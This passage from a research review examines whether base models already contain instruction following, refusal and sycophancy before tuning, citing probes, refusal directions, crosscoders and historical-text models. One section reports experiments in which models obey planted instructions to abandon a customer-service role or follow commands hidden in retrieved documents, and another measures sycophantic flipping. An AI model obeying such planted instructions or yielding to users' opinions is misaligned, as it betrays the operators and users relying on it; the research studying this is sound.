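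Text written by chatbots is a second route, and the hardest to measure. People post their conversations with chatbots, websites publish articles that chatbots wrote, and developers generate training text with earlier models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last model trained without such synthetic text. That cutoff is hard to confirm because most developers keep their data private, but a recent web crawl will contain at least some assistant-style answers.

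The third route is mid-training, when developers often deliberately add questions with answers and the kind of examples used for instruction tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in the rest of pretraining. According to Tu and colleagues, making instructions about 1% of the training samples greatly reduces the instruction tuning that a model needs later. This weakens the argument from small interventions, since a base model may need little tuning because its developer has already done some of it.

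The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, and *Olmo 3* (2025) lists what went into 100 billion tokens of mid-training:

| Kind of text | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and PDFs | 32.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning by other models | 8.3% |
| Flan (older language tasks phrased as instructions) | 5.0% |
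| Instruction-tuning data from Tülu 3, an earlier project | 1.1% |

The last row stands for about 1.45 million documents, roughly 1,400 times the number of examples in LIMA. The developers included the last two kinds of data "to prime models for instruction-tuning". When they replaced the instruction data and worked reasoning in an earlier version of the mix with other text, the average score on their base-model benchmarks fell from 50.7 to 48.8. Developers therefore have a reason to include such data even if nobody tunes the model.

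Olmo 3's developers also tried the Tülu examples with the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The resulting models kept producing the markers in their answers, which interfered with the automatic scoring, and the score on GSM8K's maths problems fell from 49.4% to 0%. The final mix therefore joins the messages with blank lines, so Olmo 3 was trained to answer requests in plain text, with nothing to indicate a conversation. Such a model may answer a plain prompt that an older base model would have continued with another question.

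Other developers also include instruction data in pretraining. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Tencent trained in five stages, with question-answer and instruction data from the second stage on. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes further by rewriting the pretraining documents themselves as instructions with answers, about three pairs per document. This produced one corpus of about 23 billion tokens and another of about 300 billion. For a model pretrained on such a corpus, it makes little sense to ask whether instruction following was present before instruction tuning.

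### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practices might affect benchmark scores. They distinguish training on the test task from cheating. A model that has seen the test questions has an unfair advantage, but a model that has practised multiple-choice questions in general has merely prepared for the kind of test. They point out that reports on Qwen, MAP Neo and OLMo 1.7 mention instruction data in pretraining. (OLMo 1.7 is a later version than the OLMo-7B that Hewitt and colleagues used.)

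They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used for pretraining, c is the amount of computation below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the accuracy advantage of newer models at equal computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

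Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more, often rising ten points or more from chance level. The Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little material of this kind, had scored no better than chance at any size. After fine-tuning, their scores rose with computation much as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did.

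Further tests suggest that the older models knew about as much as the newer ones but were worse at the multiple-choice format. The usual version of MMLU lists four options and has the model choose one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead compared how probable each answer was as a continuation of the question, without listing the options, and newer models then had no significant advantage. They made the opposite change on two other benchmarks, and newer models gained an advantage once the options were listed.

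A recent base model's high score under a plain prompt is weak evidence for latency, because it may come from practice in pretraining rather than from ordinary text. The older models provide stronger evidence, because they had the knowledge all along but lacked a way to show it, as one would expect if the ability were latent. The GSM8K result is less clear, because 600,000 examples are enough to teach much arithmetic. A model's age is also only a rough proxy for its exposure to instruction data, since newer models differ from older ones in other ways too. However, fine-tuning the older models on the practice data did recreate a gap of similar size.

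### Base models that answer without a template

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested more directly how base models treat a question. They gave six base models 500 mathematics problems with no surrounding text and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text, regardless of the answer's quality. They repeated this with two templates, which are fixed texts placed around the question. One describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before it answers, and the other uses Qwen's own chat markers.

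The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the first template. The Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the questions without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model".

For two Qwen2.5 models trained further on mathematics, adding anything to the question also reduced accuracy. The average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

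| Prompt | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Template describing a conversation | 7.9 | 0.0 |

GPT-3 showed the reverse pattern, since worked examples usually helped it a lot. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. The developers did use question-answer pairs from chat models in pretraining, but the format is a guess. If it is right, pretraining raised

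log p(question, answer) = log p(question) + log p(answer | question).

Instruction tuning raises the second term, so the model would in effect have been instruction-tuned during pretraining, except that it would also have learned to predict the question. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the instruction following of Qwen2.5 base models to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining.

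DeepSeek-V3-Base behaved differently on the same questions, which counts against the argument that any base model should answer a mathematics question because textbooks also print solutions after problems. Its improvement with a template fits the idea that instruction following is latent, because describing a conversation can't teach a model to solve problems. But Liu and colleagues inferred that DeepSeek-V3-Base is "nearly pure" from its behaviour, not from its data, so its results don't prove that a model without instruction data would do the same.

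### Watching the behaviour appear

Researchers can use published checkpoints to see whether a model's behaviour changes when instruction data enter training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) did this with 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories, testing for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who offers an opinion but no evidence.

Each test begins with a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position, and they run each story with both verdicts. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and asks for a final verdict. From the probabilities of the words "wrong" and "acceptable",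 they calculate how likely the model is to flip, meaning to abandon the verdict it was given. Their main measure is

S = ½ Σ [flip(opposing opinion) − flip(neutral remark)],

summed over the two planted verdicts and averaged over 240 stories. At 0, the opinion makes no difference. Subtracting the neutral condition is important, because at the end of its first pretraining stage Olmo 3 7B flipped 46% of the time even after a neutral remark.

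The three histories that Huang and Cai follow most closely look quite different:

| Model | Before mid-training or fine-tuning | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage | 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training |
| Apertus 8B | 0.08 to 0.26 throughout pretraining | From 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Already present at the first published checkpoint | No lasting trend over 53 checkpoints |

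Olmo 3's score jumped when instruction data was added in mid-training. However, mid-training also added mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and Huang and Cai say that they can't tell which of these caused the jump. Apertus's pretraining data also contained instruction-style text, but its score stayed low, so such text doesn't always raise the score. K2-Horizon's first published checkpoint comes too late to show when the behaviour began.

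Part of the jump also comes from the neutral condition. A 46% flip rate after a neutral remark caps the score at 0.54, so to reach 0.59, Olmo 3 must have become at least 5 percentage points more likely to keep its verdict when nobody objected. Mid-training therefore seems to have taught it something about conversation in general, including that an assistant usually stands by what it has just said. Its tendency to adopt an opinion stated in the first message, before it had given a verdict, hardly changed.

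Sycophancy is only a proxy for instruction following. A user who says "I'm fairly confident this was acceptable" hasn't asked for anything, and a good assistant can follow every instruction without adopting the user's opinion. Later training turned Olmo 3 7B into an instruction-following assistant while lowering its sycophancy score. The proxy does measure whether the user's turn influences the assistant's next answer, which is necessary for following instructions in a conversation.

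Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, came closer to measuring latency by testing how much a checkpoint improves when training gives it no information about the right answers. They used reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems but assigned the rewards at random. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and one after just 5 billion tokens of mid-training. They trained both on the same answers with the same rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

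With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers written by the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Results varied widely between runs. The best run raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier one never finished above 14.0%. A random reward can't teach arithmetic, so the later checkpoint must already have had the skill in a form that was easy to bring out.

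In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint with 50 billion tokens of mid-training and replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction was therefore enough to produce useful behaviour without a problem to solve.

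These results suggest that mid-training can make an ability latent, meaning that a small push brings it out. They cover only arithmetic, which OLMo-2's mid-training data specifically targeted, so they may not apply to requests for letters or advice.

Instruction data also don't bring out every kind of behaviour. Qin and colleagues ran Tencent's model as a software agent by having it continue a log of commands and results that began with a few steps taken by another model. After the second training stage, which included instruction data, it fixed 10.2% of the software problems on a single attempt. After the third, which added records of agents at work, it fixed 27.3%. The third stage also taught the model to handle longer texts, so the records may not explain the whole increase.

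### Models trained on old text

A cleaner test requires a model trained on text without chatbot answers or instruction datasets. Text from before computers is a good candidate. It includes instructional works such as cookbooks, catechisms and guides to letter writing, but nobody wrote any of it to train an assistant.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Some later text slipped through, and the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Given a few example Python functions in its prompt, it solved some simple programming problems, in one case reversing a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. This modest in-context learning evidently doesn't depend on training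 on code or chat transcripts.

To make Talkie follow instructions, Levine and colleagues first tuned it on pairs of requests and responses taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then trained it on its own answers to new requests, using ratings by the chatbot Claude. During this step, the average rating for instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Talkie had already been tuned on the old manuals when it scored 2.0, so that tuning alone had not made it good at following instructions. Even the finished version has trouble with complicated requests. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that Talkie seemed to struggle with the complexity of fill-in-the-blank questions.

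Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter about the tuning data. Their TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. For tuning, they made 1,030 examples modelled on LIMA. Each response in the 1,000 single-turn examples uses only words from an old source passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the instructions for these examples, and people checked them. A version of TypewriterLM wrote the instructions for a second set of 287,860 pairs.

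They asked the base and tuned models whether they knew about a historical event and, if so, to explain it and give the year. The table shows the shares of events before each model's cutoff date for which the answer added something correct to the question, and for which it also gave the right year:

| Model | Added something correct | Also gave the right year |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 8.8% | 2.9% |
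| Talkie, tuned | 53.3% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 20.5% | 3.6% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 20.3% | 6.2% |

The base models rarely gave a useful answer to a plain request. Tuning on a thousand examples more than tripled TypewriterLM's score in the first column, and using 280 times as many examples raised it no further. This is what we would expect if tuning brings out knowledge instead of supplying it, although the larger set did help with years. Talkie's bigger improvement is harder to interpret because its tuning included conversations with Claude, which could have taught it some history.

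The tuned models are still weak at following broader instructions. Luo and colleagues selected 376 AlpacaEval requests that a model without modern knowledge could answer. On these, TypewriterLM tuned on 1,030 examples won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model tuned on answers by modern chatbots. The two were therefore about equally good, but GPT-1900 is also weak. On 263 suitable items from IFEval, it followed 15.4% of the individual instructions, and the tuned Talkie followed 22.6%. Tuning on the small TypewriterLM set gave significantly worse results than tuning on Talkie's. By comparison, the untuned Qwen3-14B-Base scored 69.2 on the full benchmark.

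This difference can't all be attributed to instruction data, because the historical models also learned from far less text, much of it full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on uncorrected scans learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people transcribed. They also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computation, which allows a fairer comparison. They publish the models on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, where they offer the twin for controlled experiments. Their own comparison covers knowledge, language, arithmetic and coding. Tuning both models on the same thousand responses, without the requests, would show how much the modern web contributes to instruction following.

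### How far the objection reaches

The behaviour of a recent base model can't by itself show what ordinary text teaches, because the pretraining corpus may also have contained instruction data. Qwen3-14B-Base's high IFEval score is therefore not evidence that books and web pages teach a model to follow instructions. Amram's finding that base models can detect hidden prompts is also weaker evidence than it looked, since he used base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 families, whose developers put chat or instruction data into pretraining.

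The objection that pretraining corpora already contain instruction data is much weaker against the older results. OLMo-7B answered general requests after response tuning, although its developers had not deliberately added instruction data. GPT-3 came out before there were chatbot transcripts to collect. TypewriterLM provides some independent support, because it began to answer questions after a thousand examples. Together, these results make it likely that ordinary text teaches a model to link requests with answers, but too weakly to be useful without tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' IFEval results for models from before mid-training are consistent with this.

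The objection also doesn't affect the claim that matters most to someone building a classifier, which is that the ability is in the model's weights before fine-tuning starts. That is true whether the model learned it from Tülu examples in mid-training or from old letters and forums. The origin could still affect how well the ability survives fine-tuning. An ability learned from a few billion tokens near the end of pretraining might be easier to remove than one that the whole corpus supports, or it might be harder because the model was trained on it so directly. None of these studies tests which is true.

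## Refusals and embedded instructions inside base models

Most of the evidence so far comes from the text base models write or the probabilities they assign to a given text. Neither shows everything a network computes. A classification head works directly from one of the network's vectors, so the information in those vectors before tuning matters for classifiers as well as chatbots.

### Probes and directions

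Researchers call the numbers in a network's vectors activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on them. To test whether a layer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, a researcher records its vector h for many requests of both kinds, then fits weights w and a constant b so that

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the others. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the network itself stays unchanged. A two-label classification head has essentially the same form, so a probe that works on the last layer has found a distinction that a head could learn to use.

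A direction is usually the difference between two averages:

r = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests.

If the vectors had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction r would be their difference, (2, 0). Researchers can add r to the activations while the model runs. If the model then refuses harmless requests, the direction influences refusals rather than only correlating with them. Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

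A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied requests that call for a particular tool, such as a weather service. They averaged the activations for a few example requests per tool and matched each new request to the closest average. In Gemma and Llama base models, this often identified the right tool, although the models were poor at writing the tool call. Supplying the start of the answer in the required format didn't help Gemma.

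A separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the tool about as well as the base models' activations did. So although this result looks like a latent ability, the activations may contain only the topic of the request. The response-ranking test has the same weakness.

### Base models that refuse

Refusals are a useful test because researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits Connor Kissane and colleagues (2024) with finding that base models refuse too. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%.

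They then used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute one refusal direction in each chat model and another in its base model. Adding either direction to the base model's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and could also make it refuse harmless ones. The base models could therefore already turn the chat model's direction into a refusal.

Further tests on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B suggested that the base and chat versions rely on the same direction. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism in these models.

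LLaMA 1 7B gave less consistent results. The base model refused about half the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. The direction from the base model often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Some of their other tests of a shared direction failed on LLaMA, so tuning may have changed its refusal mechanism more.

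### Whether these were pure base models

Readers of the study objected that some of these models may have learned from more than ordinary web text. Qwen2's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and Qwen 1.5's may have done the same. Google filtered unsafe content out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, which could also affect how the model continues a harmful request. These models also came out after ChatGPT, so their web text probably includes some of ChatGPT's refusals.

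Developers can also deliberately add refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset made by rewriting harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. If a base model trained on such data refuses a request, that isn't evidence that models learn to refuse from ordinary text.

LLaMA 1 provides the best evidence against this objection, because its web text predates ChatGPT's release. After readers commented, Kissane and colleagues also tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on an older public dataset. It refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant.

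Neither result shows that these models had learned to refuse as a chatbot does. Pythia's answers, like LLaMA's, included many incompetent refusals. Apologies for not knowing how to help are common on the web, and counting opening phrases doesn't distinguish them from decisions not to help. The 100% figure also covers only harmful requests, so Pythia may have been refusing almost any request.

However, a base model can refuse selectively. Du and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The model did this before any fine-tuning, but it is recent enough to have learned to refuse from chatbot text in its pretraining data, so the result doesn't show that ordinary text is enough to teach refusal.

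### How much of the refusal direction survives tuning

Kissane and colleagues had applied the chat model's direction to the base model. Du and colleagues also tested the reverse. They computed a refusal direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and added it to two tuned versions. One had received only supervised fine-tuning, on a public dataset, and the other was Meta's finished Instruct model. The shares of requests that each version refused were:

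| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 98% | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. The last row supports this, but the 85% in the row above shows that the base model's direction still worked after supervised fine-tuning, at least in this test. Meta's longer training may have changed the mechanism more, or its data may have differed in some relevant way.

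These results are compatible with those of Kissane and colleagues, although Du and colleagues also found limited transfer from base to chat models in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. A base model can respond to the chat model's direction even if it rarely produces that direction by itself. The base model's own direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests. The model doesn't refuse most of these requests, so the direction may mainly represent their subject matter. In a chat model, the same comparison also separates refused requests from answered ones.

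The representation of truth changed less. A probe for whether a statement is true, trained on the base model's activations, worked about as well on the Instruct model as a probe trained on the Instruct model itself. On statements about cities and countries, for example, the base-trained probe was 95.9% accurate and the Instruct-trained probe was 94.7% accurate. Du and colleagues did not compare instruction following, because they found it hard to define well and to verify in a base model.

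*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar contrast in OLMo-3-7B. The base model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the tuned model's. In a control that accounted for the shape of the activations, 95% of values were below 0.070, so the similarity is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so the base model was not gradually approaching the tuned model's refusal mechanism.

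Reblitz-Richardson compares this similarity of 0.155 with that of directions for moral content, which reached 0.999 similarity to their final pretraining form. But the 0.999 describes the end of pretraining, whereas the 0.155 spans the step to a tuned model. A fairer comparison is 0.757, the similarity for moral content after supervised fine-tuning. The gap is still large, which supports the idea that pretraining teaches a model to recognise morally relevant content, while later training builds most of the link from harmful requests to refusals.

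### Features that appear after tuning

Refusals are only one kind of behaviour, and a direction finds only the contrast that a researcher decided to look for. A crosscoder searches for differences without a list of topics. It is a small network trained to rebuild the activations of two models from one shared list of features:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ,base and h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ,chat,

leaving out a constant for each model. Here fⱼ is how active feature j is on a given text, and dⱼ is the vector that the feature adds in each model. If dⱼ,base is close to zero and dⱼ,chat isn't, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

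Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this test can wrongly mark features as exclusive to the chat model. The standard training method penalises long vectors, so it can shrink a base vector to zero even when the base model has the feature. A crosscoder can also give the chat model its own feature for a concept that the base model represents with several other features. The team trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed their checks. A second crosscoder, which keeps only the most active features instead of penalising long vectors, largely avoided both problems.

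The features that passed are ones a developer would expect chat tuning to add. Several respond to different reasons for refusing. Others respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, or requests that leave out necessary information. Some concern ordinary instructions, such as requests to summarise or rewrite a text or keep to a certain length. GPT-2 could already summarise text, though poorly, so a feature for summarisation requests suggests that tuning adds a representation of the request even when models could already do the task without it.

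This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that tuning has made active on different texts. About 40% of the chat features are active mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Little in pretraining would have taught the base model to treat these markers as the start of an answer, so some of the new features may reflect the format more than a new understanding of requests. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also points out that standard crosscoders tend to find shared features, so they can miss real differences as well as produce false ones.

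To test whether the features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added selected chat features, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far this hybrid's token probabilities were from the chat model's. Replacing all the features closed 78% of the gap at the start of a response, but 59% over whole responses. Adding only the more chat-specific half of 3,176 selected features closed 50% of the gap at the start, while adding the other half closed 6%.

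Using the chat model's activations only at the turn markers worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Much of what tuning adds therefore seems to take effect where a response begins. This fits the earlier comparison of Llama-2 with its chat version, where tuning changed the first few tokens the most.

Other comparisons found that tuning adapted something the base model already had. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) computed a direction by subtracting a tuned model's average activations when it plays other characters from its average when it behaves as its usual assistant. They added this direction to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions then described therapists, consultants and other helpful people more often, and religious or spiritual purposes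 less often.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character comes mostly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that later training adds associations such as being an AI. The direction came from the tuned models, so the experiment shows that base models can respond to it, but not that they would adopt this character when given a request.

Individual attention heads also show a mix of effects that exist before tuning and effects that tuning strengthens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that contribute to agreeing with a user. The ten strongest late heads had almost the same average effect in the base and tuned models, 0.118 and 0.117. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model averaged 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. That difference exaggerates the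 change, because the heads were chosen for being strongest after tuning. Across all the early heads, the effects were about a third larger in the tuned model.

### An embedded instruction in a base and a tuned model

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison closest to the problem of classifiers. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B-Base and its tuned version, Qwen3-4B, with identical prompts. They gave each model the role of a customer-service agent for a fictional company and told it to answer only questions about the company. They then sent it 300 messages with instructions to abandon that role and counted how often it complied.

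| Measure | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a probe for planted instructions, first layer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of planted instructions that the model carried out | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The probe had to distinguish the 300 messages from 60 ordinary customer questions. Wen and colleagues conclude that pretraining builds a representation of such instructions and that tuning suppresses compliance with them.

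The probe result supports this less strongly than the perfect score suggests. The first layer has done little processing beyond identifying the words, and ordinary customer questions share few words with the planted instructions. When Wen and colleagues used 100 harmless questions with similar vocabulary, the first-layer AUC in the tuned model fell to 0.888. When they altered the spelling of the instructions, a first-layer detector found only 13.3% of them.

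A detector on layer 24 of the tuned model's 36 layers scored 0.993 on the harder questions and found all the respelled instructions, which suggests that the tuned model represents more than the wording. Wen and colleagues report no such test for the base model, so its perfect score may mean only that the two sets of messages use different words.

A model that recognises a planted instruction may still either obey or resist it. In the tuned model, Wen and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token of the prompt with the average from cases where the model had resisted. Doing this at layers up to 18 changed few answers, but doing it at layer 24 turned about 90% of the compliant answers into refusals. The same first-layer information can therefore accompany very different behaviour, depending on how later layers process it.

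The difference in compliance is more informative than the probe scores. The tuned model was following an instruction when it kept to the customer-service role, so it had not become worse at following instructions in general. It had apparently learned which of two conflicting instructions to act on. Tuning can therefore teach a model which instructions to ignore as well as how to follow them.

The size of the difference may not carry over to other models or prompts. Wen and colleagues compared only one pair of models, from a family whose developers have put instruction data into pretraining. They gave the base model a chat-style prompt, which can distort a base model's behaviour, as the earlier failure of Qwen3-1.7B-Base in chat format shows. They also tested commands in the user's own message, not commands inside text that the model should treat as data.

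Wen and colleagues tested commands of that second kind inside retrieved documents given to the tuned model. It carried out 25% of them in a set of 600, but 73% in a pilot set of 60 that presented the text as support tickets. Framing can therefore affect compliance at least as much as tuning the base model does.

Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a base model will ignore embedded instructions just because it hasn't been trained as an assistant. Jatmo starts from a base model to avoid the general instruction following that chat tuning teaches, but it also loses whatever chat tuning teaches about which instructions to resist.

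## Whether fine-tuning erases earlier abilities or only masks them

Fine-tuning a model for one job often makes it worse at others. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), the score on at least one benchmark collapsed in 13 of 14 combinations of model and training task. A low score may mean that tuning erased an ability, or that it only masked it, so that the weights behind the ability remain but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. If tuning erased the general ability to follow instructions, a classifier couldn't follow a command planted in its input. A masked ability could return when the model receives an unusual input or a developer trains it again.

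Researchers look for masked abilities by changing the prompt, reading the model's activations, or retraining it briefly to see how fast the ability comes back. Retraining can also teach the ability from scratch, so this test needs either a control model that never had the ability or questions whose answers aren't in the retraining data.

### When the output format takes over

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-weight Google model pretrained to fill gaps in text. They used RTE, a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where the answer is always "True" or "False". During tuning, they also tested the model on other tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more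 than 99% of its translations into German were too. The chess-tuned models similarly answered almost every instruction with a game.

The model learned this format before it learned the task. Wang and colleagues showed this by shuffling the labels in RTE, which left only the format to learn. They compared the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, on the shuffled and the real data. At the start of tuning, the two gradients had a cosine similarity close to 1, so the model was learning little from the real data besides the format. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

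Their method, ProMoT, separates the two kinds of learning. In the first stage, the developer freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. It can absorb the format but has too little capacity for much else. In the second stage, the developer freezes the soft prompt and tunes the model's weights with the prompt still attached. Anyone who wants to use the model for a different task removes the soft prompt. The scores below are for prompts with four worked examples, except for RTE, which had none:

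| Task | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the trained task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 |
| English to German | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Entailment in another dataset (CB) | 51.8 | 82.1 | 67.9 |

ProMoT kept nearly all of the model's in-context learning score on trivia but less than half of its score on translation. The order of the stages was essential, since training the soft prompt and the weights together left the trivia score below 1.

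Most of the damage therefore came from the format rather than from learning to judge entailment. The comparison doesn't show that the ordinarily tuned model still had its old abilities, because ProMoT is a separate training run and didn't restore that model. Nor does a score of zero show that the abilities were lost, since a model that answers "True" to everything would score zero even if its ability in German were intact.

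### Forgetting as a wrong guess about the task

A prompt usually doesn't name its task, so the model has to infer it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, credit Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan with the hypothesis that forgetting comes from a fault in this inference. (Their paper is *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, 2024.) In Bayesian terms,

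p(task | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | task) × p(task).

Tuning on one task raises p(task) for that task, perhaps so far that it wins even when the prompt fits another task much better.

Suppose that a model can do only two things, answer trivia questions and judge entailment. A certain trivia question has a probability of 0.5 under the trivia task and 0.01 under the entailment task. The numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that someone rewords the question so that it looks nothing like the tuning data:

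| Situation | Trivia | Entailment | Chance that the model treats it as trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 99.8% |
| After tuning | 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999 | 4.8% |
| After tuning, reworded | 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.999 × 0.00001 = 0.00001 | 98.0% |

The model's knowledge of trivia is the same in all three rows. Tuning changed only how often the model uses it, and an unfamiliar prompt undoes the change without retraining. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha and colleagues for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. For a single-task model, the hypothesis implies that the inputs most likely to bring back the old behaviour are those least like the tuning data, so a developer who tests on similar data won't see them.

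Jiang, Li and colleagues measured a model's knowledge separately from its ability to use that knowledge on request. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks in a row using LoRA, which trains small added matrices. They then tested the same knowledge in a plain form, where the model continued a sentence such as "The capital city of Japan is", and in an instruction form, where it had to give the number of the right city in a list. On general test sets unrelated to the training, average accuracy fell by 10.2 points in the instruction form but rose by 1.9 in the plain form. With worked examples in the prompt, the drop in the instruction form was larger, at 14.7 points.

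To find out where the loss occurred, they built an instruction vector for each task. They ran prompts containing worked examples and averaged the output of every attention head at the last token. They then gave the model examples with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The instruction vector adds up the averages of the ten heads with the largest effect:

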